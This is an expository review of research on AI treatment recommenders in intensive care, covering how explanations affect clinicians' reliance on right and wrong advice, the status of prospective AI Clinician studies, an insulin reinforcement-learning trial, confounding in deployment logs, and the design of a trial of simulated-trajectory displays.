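Nurses adjust many treatments hour by hour, but most of this research has concerned doctors. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed four physicians and four intensive-care nurses at a German university hospital a mock-up of a program that recommends ventilator settings. Future users had already chosen five kinds of explanation from 17, and the researchers divided these between two screens. The main screen showed the program's level of certainty and warned of highly unusual input values. A second screen, opened with a button, showed which inputs had been available and which had mattered most, along with a simplified rule that approximated how the program reached its recommendations.

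Both groups liked the main screen. The nurses wanted little else and found the second screen too detailed. The physicians wanted the fullest list of inputs, with each value and the time it was measured. They thought they, not the program, should judge whether a value was out of date. Both groups understood the chart of important measurements, but one physician asked what should follow from it, and the nurses doubted they would use it.

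All four physicians wanted the simplified rule removed. Three rated it easy to understand, but all four thought it unsuitable for clinical work. They feared that inexperienced colleagues would learn unproven medical rules from it and feel falsely secure. This is a sensible objection to using a distilled decision tree at the bedside, but it does not apply to developers who use one to look for faults. The researchers withdrew the rule after the physicians objected, so the nurses never saw it.

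The difference between the professions may partly reflect prior involvement, since all four physicians had taken part in earlier stages of the project and the nurses were new to it. Participants also didn't have to treat a patient, even an invented one, so the study shows what they liked but not what they would have used.

An earlier pilot at Imperial College's hospitals in London came closer to following a patient over time. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight or nine doctors and nurses (the paper gives both figures). In one part, participants saw readings for a 45-year-old woman with sepsis, along with the AI Clinician's recommended doses, at four, seven and ten hours. By seven hours, her mean arterial pressure was 99, well above the target of 65, and she was passing almost no urine. The program still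 recommended some vasopressor and nearly twice as much fluid as she had been given.

The nurses checked this advice against the treatment targets. One did not understand why the vasopressor should continue once blood pressure had reached its target, and another worried about fluid overload. A junior doctor on a night shift would follow the program only if its advice seemed sensible and matched their own view, and would otherwise prefer a colleague's opinion. Used this way, the program could reassure a doctor but would never directly change a treatment, though it might still help if a disagreement led the doctor to call a colleague.

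### What this means for showing a trajectory

None of these studies showed clinicians a simulated course, so their lessons for such displays are inferences. On the ward rounds, doctors saw little use for AI in the first hours of sepsis, when protocols largely determine treatment. They were more interested in help with later decisions, such as how much more fluid to give or what to suspect when a patient fails to improve. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found the same preference among five clinicians who talked through a sepsis case in Atlanta. In the same study, ten of 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them opt in to a change. However, the mock-ups differed in several ways at once, and the study measured only what people found acceptable.

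Several doctors wanted to assess the patient themselves before seeing the AI's findings. A trajectory could therefore stay hidden until the doctor has formed a plan. This would suit how doctors work, but it might not protect against bad advice, since making a choice before seeing the AI's advice did not reduce over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

Simulated courses might be most useful for judging a patient's response to treatment. Many doctors resolve uncertainty by giving a little fluid and watching what happens. As one put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A display could predict the woman's blood pressure, urine output and oxygen level one hour after 250 mL of fluid, rather than ending with a discharge on day five. If her pressure then failed to rise and her oxygen fell, the doctor would have reason to distrust the rest of the simulated course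 and to examine her heart. A model with four-hour steps cannot make this prediction, and developers would first have to test whether a model has learned what fluid does.

A screen that shows what other doctors chose should give the number of similar patients who received the whole combination of treatments, separately from any claim about benefit. If there are too few such patients, it should label the plan as untested in these records, so that clinicians don't mistake a missing estimate for a poor one.

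The two-level layout suits trajectories because a set of roll-outs takes time to read, but many people will never open the second level. The nurses in Germany said this, and the British clinicians in the antibiotic experiment opened the explanation in only 9% of cases. Jung and colleagues therefore advise against putting necessary information only on the second screen. For the woman's noon recommendation, the warnings about her old lactate value, the low support and her heart belong on the first screen, and the simulated courses could go on the second.

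## What do studies of AI explanations elsewhere in medicine show?

The main sepsis experiment that compared AI advice with and without an explanation involved only 86 doctors, and nobody knew the correct dose for any of the patients. Researchers have tested explanations far more often in diagnosis, where they can mark each answer right or wrong. For example, a biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma.

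Diagnosis is usually a single decision about a fixed set of facts, whereas in sepsis the dose given at noon affects the patient's condition at 16:00. The doctor can then correct a poor dose, but the effects of several slightly poor doses can add up. An explanation of a diagnosis can point to something visible in an image, while an explanation of a dose depends on predicting what the drug will do. Experiments on diagnosis are therefore good evidence about how doctors respond to explanations, but weaker evidence about whether explanations would improve dosing.

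### Counting studies and pooling them

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirty-six studies concerned diagnosis and three concerned prescribing. Only two took place in real clinical practice. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found harm.

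This count is hard to interpret, because "no effect" often means only that the difference a study found could have been due to chance. Suppose explanations always raise accuracy from 70% to 75%, and each study compares 200 independent decisions made with an explanation to 200 made without one. Each study would then have a 20% chance of a significant result, so about ten of 13 would report no effect even though the benefit was real in all of them. A count also gives a study of 30 doctors as much weight as one of 400, and doesn't show how large the effect is.

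A meta-analysis avoids these problems by averaging the effects themselves. It divides each study's difference in accuracy by the standard deviation between participants, which gives an effect *d*, and then gives more weight to the more precise studies:

$$\bar d=\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Here *v* is the variance of a study's estimate due to chance, and τ² is the variance of the true effect across studies.

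Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from medicine and other fields. People who had AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people with the advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). The second difference is so small that a randomly chosen person with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person with the advice alone only about 52.5% of the time. This difference was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

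Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers, so the result does not cover choosing a dose on a continuous scale. The analysis also left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help, a common design in medicine. In one such experiment, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Here too, most of the gain came from the prediction.

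An average effect near zero can combine a benefit when the AI is right with a harm when it is wrong. Haag could not test for this because most of the studies did not report the necessary data. The most informative experiments examine the effects of right and wrong advice separately.

### Explanations of wrong advice

In the simulated ward round at Imperial College, safe and unsafe doses came with identical explanations, so doctors could not have detected faulty reasoning by reading them. In an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023, the explanation did expose the fault. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

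The researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of those six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density typical of old age.

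| AI model | Change in accuracy with predictions alone | Change with predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but this difference was not significant. Its interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

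To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, guess that the model was using thin bones as a sign of age, and realize that it was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The American exemption for decision-support software rests on the assumption that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely on it too heavily. In this experiment, many clinicians could see part of that basis and still followed the model.

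Written explanations can make wrong advice more harmful, at least for people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to decide whether moles were harmless or melanomas. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

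| Shown with the AI's answer and confidence | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the bare answer, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, the text improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 58% of the time:

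$$4.8p=6.5(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{6.5}{11.3}=0.58$$

This AI was right 83% of the time, so average accuracy was about three points higher with the text. But a missed melanoma and a false alarm count as equal errors in that average, and most of the improvement from AI was in recognizing harmless moles. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the text, which misled people most when the AI was wrong.

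The similar images were biased because the program showed only images with the same diagnosis as its prediction. A person who received a wrong prediction of melanoma saw real melanomas and no harmless moles that looked the same. A sepsis display could easily repeat this mistake by showing only past patients who received the recommended dose. It should also show similar patients who received other doses.

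Tests have shown that explanations affect right and wrong advice differently, but the effects vary between studies. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations tended to make wrong advice more damaging. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it, as designers hope.

### Does expertise protect doctors?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, which was to look at photographs of skin diseases and type in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the AI's prediction alone, and by 17.7 points when the prediction came with a written explanation.

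Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation. This is accurate, but the eight-point gap was not statistically significant, with fewer than 40 doctors for each format. The published interval runs from about 21 points worse with the text explanation to four points better.

More strikingly, wrong advice reportedly had little effect on the doctors' accuracy, whatever the explanation. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is a plausible reason for the result, but the experiment didn't test it, and the doctors may have been less resistant to wrong advice than their accuracy suggests. A group that is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points.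 If a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if all their correct final answers were on cases the AI got right. A doctor with average unaided accuracy who ignores the AI on two cases where it is wrong will still misdiagnose both 78% of the time (0.885²), so she could be labeled deferential without having deferred. The researchers found that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice, but the definition itself would tend to produce that result.

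The best evidence that expertise is protective comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors and relied more on the AI. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, two studies likewise found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. But nine studies found similar overall gains from AI for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Researchers can't assign experience at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain these results.

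Xu and colleagues also found that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could help in a hospital, where a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague. For the general public, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Even clinicians in the same job can respond very differently to AI explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images at each of three stages: without AI, with the AI's estimate, and with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the scan to similar parts of earlier scans of fetuses whose age was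 known.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. Given the published spread, adding the explanation could have made the error anywhere from about seven days smaller to four days larger. The AI alone was off by an average of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. But they normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus rather than judging by eye, so they may have been more willing to follow the AI than they would be in their usual work.

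Some participants did worse with explanations than without them. One person's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues also measured *appropriate reliance*, which means relying on the AI when its estimate is better than the participant's own and not when it is worse. This rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not a significant change, although participants became significantly more confident.

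Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit. But with ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. The clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved (a correlation of 0.74). Doctors' ratings showed no such link in the experiment with the AI Clinician, so developers should not treat a good rating as evidence that an explanation works.

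### The format of a written explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. The radiologists worked without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 is now well out of date.

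Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support another explanation at least as well.

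| Output | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases in which the model's explanation was correct from those in which it was not. GPT-4's diagnoses were more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also received better advice. It got one more case in 20 right than with the short answer, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer, so the reasoning did not visibly help them catch errors.

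Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they instead kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. That comparison is fairer, but it also removes many of the cases in which the model's help mattered most.

The list of diagnoses did worst, even though doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options may have made the radiologists less likely to consider a sixth. The list's wrong answers may also have been harder to recognize, because the three formats were not wrong about the same cases. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake unaided is also counted as having followed the advice. A screen that lists several sepsis doses could narrow a doctor's thinking in the same way,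 but that is an inference from a very different task.

Researchers have tested explanation formats by random assignment, but no format has proved reliably best. Haag found no significant difference between charts of important features, similar examples, and statements of what would have changed the AI's answer. Results on the timing of advice are also mixed. When Xu and colleagues showed the AI's written explanation before the doctors made their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential rose by 19 points, but across all formats the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first.

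### Can the user check the advice?

An explanation might help users most when it gives them something they can check without trusting the AI. Several of the results fit this inference, but none of these experiments tested it by randomly varying whether users could make such a check.

The closest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, in which physicians, nearly all specialists in skin disease, could check the AI's answers against the sources it cited. When most of the physicians who rated a question judged that at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. With the AI's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

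The danger was wrong answers that seemed to have support, because physicians usually gave up their own correct answers for these. The physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have rated a source more generously because the AI had already persuaded them. A source can also support a general statement that does not apply to the patient. For example, a guideline may correctly recommend fluid for sepsis, but that does not mean a woman with a weak heart should get another half-litre.

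The Michigan experiment is the best evidence against relying on such checks. Clinicians could see that the heat map highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most of the harm remained. A useful check probably has to show the doctor plainly what would count against the advice, and she needs time to carry it out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users find very reassuring. Both are likely in septic shock, where a doctor may have only minutes to decide while a simulated recovery is on the screen.

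Doctors treating sepsis also have fewer chances to learn which explanations to distrust. A dermatologist who follows bad advice may learn of the mistake when the biopsy result arrives, but no later test shows that a dose was wrong. Researchers know little about such learning even in diagnosis. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

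## What has been tested with real patients?

Very few of the experiments described so far changed a real patient's treatment. The doctors worked with old records, written cases or a mannequin. Sepsis recommenders have hardly been tested on real patients. The most informative tests on patients concern insulin.

### From a score to a trial

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for a treatment recommender in six rungs. Researchers first show that the problem makes clinical sense, then check that the records can support the comparison, estimate the policy's value, and look for conditions under which it fails. The last two rungs are prospective studies, which follow new patients, and monitoring after launch. There are several very different kinds of prospective study, and the table separates them from a retrospective score.

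| Study | Who sees the advice? | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective score | Researchers, long after treatment | Whether the policy looks promising under stated assumptions |
| Silent running | Nobody who is treating the patient | Whether the program works on live data, and where it disagrees with doctors |
| Supervised use | The treating doctor, who can refuse it | Whether doctors use the advice, and whether obvious harm follows |
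| Randomized trial | Treating doctors in one group only | Whether the advice changes patients' outcomes |

The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) calls a silent trial a key first step before deployment. In one, the program would log its noon recommendation for the woman with pneumonia without displaying it. Developers could then discover, without putting her at risk, that her lactate result reached the program late. But like replay, a silent trial cannot show what half a litre of fluid would have done.

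Zhao accepts retrospective scores as an early result because they can rule out policies with poor support. But describing a high score as a clinical improvement is a mistake. The score also doesn't account for whether doctors accept, change or ignore the advice. A program that would save three patients in 100 if everyone followed it would save nobody if doctors followed it only when they had already planned the same dose.

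Another check before deployment is whether the advice looks like a human clinician's. The protocol *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned test in which 350 critical-care clinicians read written cases and try to tell a program's treatments from those of real clinicians. Under the protocol, failure to tell them apart would count as a strong early sign of safety. The test should catch bizarre doses, but it can miss a treatment that is ordinary for sepsis and wrong for a particular patient, such as the half litre of fluid for the woman with the weak heart.

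Randomized trials of AI and computerized decision support are still rare in intensive care. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients. Eight improved some measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognized deterioration. Two reported fewer deaths, one with a sepsis prediction model and the other with an early-warning system. Such programs flag patients who need attention, which is a different task from choosing a dose. The trial reports often left out details of how clinicians interacted with the software.

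### The AI Clinician in British hospitals

Imperial College London planned two prospective studies of the AI Clinician, called XP1 and XP2. The ethics committee gave its opinion on XP1 in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. XP1 began by running the system at two London hospital trusts with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. A second stage was to display the advice.

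The registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* gives a target of just 15 participants. The evaluators, senior intensive-care doctors, would state what fluid and vasopressor doses they would give, both before and after seeing the program's doses. They would also rate its advice on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". Recording the first dose is a strength because it separates doctors who changed their minds from those who already agreed with the program.

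XP2 was to put the program on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. Bedside doctors would see the advice and, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, record whether the suggested dose seemed appropriate, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The system would also log its delays and failures, missing data, and the doses patients received. It would track patients' vital signs, hourly organ-failure scores for up to 48 hours, and deaths in hospital.

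The study excluded patients who were not receiving full active care. This was a sensible guard against the comfort-care problem, though it might not have excluded the man with lung cancer. The registered list does not include Q-values, support or a copy of the screen, and neither study planned to vary the explanation, so even complete results would not show the value of transparency.

Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal (2022) wrote in *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* that the AI Clinician had entered prospective evaluation in four British units. They presumably meant XP1, because XP2 did not enter the registry until 2023. Syfrah (2023), a website that copies trial registrations, lists XP2 as due to run from February to June 2023 with 64 participants, and its present status as unknown. Its copy of the XP1 entry shows that Imperial was recruiting and University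 College London Hospitals had not started.

No results from either study appear to have been published by December 2026. The XP2 registration describes XP1 as having tested the program's safety, but gives no figures. The studies may have stalled for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. But eight years after the best-known sepsis recommender was published, there is no public evidence that it has benefited a patient.

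XP2 was only a feasibility study to prepare for a large randomized trial. In the XP1 registration, the team estimated that the program could reduce mortality by a relative 10%. The original off-policy scores implied a much larger benefit, about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. A trial would need about 5,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of 10%, such as from 22% to 19.8%.

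### Insulin for type 2 diabetes

Reinforcement learning has been tested with patients in a Shanghai hospital. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an insulin recommender from the records of 12,981 inpatients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*). Its patient model predicts how a patient's glucose will change. A second part chooses doses, and it learned from treatment courses simulated with the patient model and by imitating doctors.

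After comparing the program with doctors on old cases, the researchers tried it on 16 inpatients for five days. Supervising physicians decided whether to adopt each dose it recommended, and they adopted 90.2% of them. The patients did not know about the intervention, and the trial had no comparison group.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean finger-prick glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
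| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Patients' glucose fell substantially, they spent no more time at dangerously low levels, and none had severe hypoglycemia. But with only 16 patients, seeing no severe events is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. More importantly, the trial cannot show how much the program added, because the patients were in the hospital to get their glucose under control, and regular meals and ordinary insulin adjustments would also have lowered it. Wang and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept and call for a large randomized trial at several hospitals.

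The high adoption rate is also hard to interpret, because a program that learned partly by imitating doctors will often recommend what the doctor already had in mind. In an earlier stage with 20 patients, adoption rose to 77.5% when endocrinologists reviewed the advice again at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust, but automation bias would have the same effect.

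All the physicians in the trial had the same interface, so the trial did not vary transparency. They rated the interface 4.57 out of 5 for being understandable. The patient model could supply a simulated glucose curve, but a doctor could hardly use it to choose between two similar doses. The model's predictions up to a day ahead were wrong by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, nearly as much as the whole improvement during the trial.

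Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital has also run the insulin system with explanations that He and colleagues tested in their reader study. They do not present it as a reinforcement-learning system, so its use there is at most indirect evidence about treatment recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

Even a trial comparing that system with usual care would not show whether its explanations help. Suppose patients spent 70% of their time in the target range under usual care and 78% with the system and its explanations. The dose alone might have achieved 74%, with the explanation adding four points, or it might equally have achieved 80%, with the explanation removing two. Because the explanation appears only when someone presses a button, the hospital could find out fairly easily by offering the button for a random half of its patients.

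### Why live logs can mislead

Once a program is running, its decision log accumulates evidence without a formal trial. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the doctors had planned to do. If doctors would have chosen the recommended dose anyway in 85 of 100 cases, a 90% acceptance rate means that they rejected the advice in 10 of the 15 cases where it differed from their plan and could have made a difference.

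A more tempting analysis compares patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors overrode it. The invented figures below are for a program whose advice has no effect on survival.

| Patients | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 24 of 480 died (5%) | 6 of 120 died (5%) |
| Severe illness | 48 of 120 died (40%) | 112 of 280 died (40%) |
| All | 72 of 600 died (12%) | 118 of 400 died (29.5%) |

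Doctors followed the advice for most of the milder cases and overrode it for most of the severe ones, perhaps because severely ill patients have complications that the program does not know about. This difference in severity makes following the advice seem to cut mortality by more than half. The comparison could even hide harm. If following the advice raised mortality in severe illness from 40% to 50%, 84 of the 600 patients whose doctors followed it would die. Their mortality would be 14%, still less than half the 29.5% among patients whose doctors overrode it.

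Researchers can compare patients of similar severity, as in the rows of the table, but only if the record contains what made the doctor hesitate. If the log left out the woman's ultrasound, researchers would match her with patients whose hearts were strong.

HDR UK's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* describes a plan to check whether past patients at Imperial's hospitals did better when their doses matched the algorithm's. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) found the best glucose control in patients whose insulin doses matched their recommender's, and took this as a sign that it performs well across subgroups. But the recommender suggests more insulin than doctors gave when glucose exceeds 200 mg/dL. Patients with very high glucose therefore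 tend to have doses that didn't match, whether or not the recommended dose would have helped.

The same difficulty affects TREWS, a sepsis alert that Adams and colleagues studied in more than 590,000 patient encounters. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed, and treats this as rare evidence of a meaningful benefit. The study was prospective, but it did not randomize clinicians' responses. Staff may respond late because a patient's illness is confusing, and a confusing illness could itself make death more likely. They may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, in which case the true benefit would be larger.

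Logs are better suited to detecting *drift*, a change over time in the patients, the data or the way doctors use the program. Survival at 90 days is known too late to give an early warning. The trade article *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a study by Subasri and colleagues on monitoring without outcome data. For sepsis, a hospital could track how often patients enter each state, how often lactate is missing, and how often doctors override each dose. If overrides jumped from 20% to 35% in a month, the cause might be a faulty laboratory feed, a new guideline or a new group of junior doctors. Someone would have to read the entries to find out which.

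The program can also cause drift. If doctors follow it, patients may reach states that were rare in the training records, where its predictions are least reliable. Accepted advice will then enter the next set of training data. The large fluid dose at noon had only nine precedents. After a year of acceptance it might have hundreds, and the support figure would no longer be evidence that doctors independently judged the dose sensible. Zhao asks studies to report whether recommendations alter future training data, which they can do if the log marks which doses followed advice.

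### A trial of showing trajectories

To isolate the effect of simulated courses, a trial has to keep the advice the same and vary only the display. Three groups of intensive-care units would be enough:

- usual care, with the program running silently
- the recommended dose, the age of each input, the number of similar patients who received the dose, and a chart of the patient's recorded readings
- the same screen, with several simulated courses for the next few hours added to the chart

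Comparing the two groups with advice shows the effect of the simulated courses. Both groups see a chart, so the mere presence of a graph could not explain a difference between them. The usual-care group is needed to show whether the recommender helps at all. A simulated trial with known best treatments should come first, and then the system should run silently to check its predicted readings against what happens.

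Randomizing individual patients would need fewer people, but a doctor who learned from one patient's simulated courses could apply the lesson to the next patient, who was supposed to be treated without them. Randomizing whole units avoids much of this. It is expensive, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* patients per unit and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of patients must grow by a factor of

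$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 100 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so the trial needs three times as many patients.

Mortality is probably not a feasible main outcome. If the recommender lowered it from 22% to 19.8% and the simulated courses lowered it by another 1.1 percentage points, detecting the added effect of the simulated courses would take about 20,000 patients in each group, even before tripling. Whether doctors stop unsafe advice is a more practical outcome. By the estimate made for the ward simulation, each group would need about 210 unsafe recommendations. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe and each patient receives six recommendations a day for three days, each group would need about 600 patients, or 1,700 if the same factor of three applies.

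Researchers could not ethically give doctors deliberately bad advice about real patients, so they would have to wait for the program's own errors and block extreme doses with a fixed rule in both groups. Clinicians who did not know which screen the doctor had seen would judge each recommendation from the information available at the time. The trial would also have to count refusals of safe advice. Because the raters agreed poorly in the study by Chen and colleagues, the trial would need several judges per decision and probably more patients than these figures suggest.

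The analysis should compare all patients by the screen their unit was assigned, including those whose doctors never looked at the simulated courses. Comparing patients by whether their doctors chose to look would mix the effect of the display with the difficulty of the case, as with the optional explanations in the antibiotic experiment.
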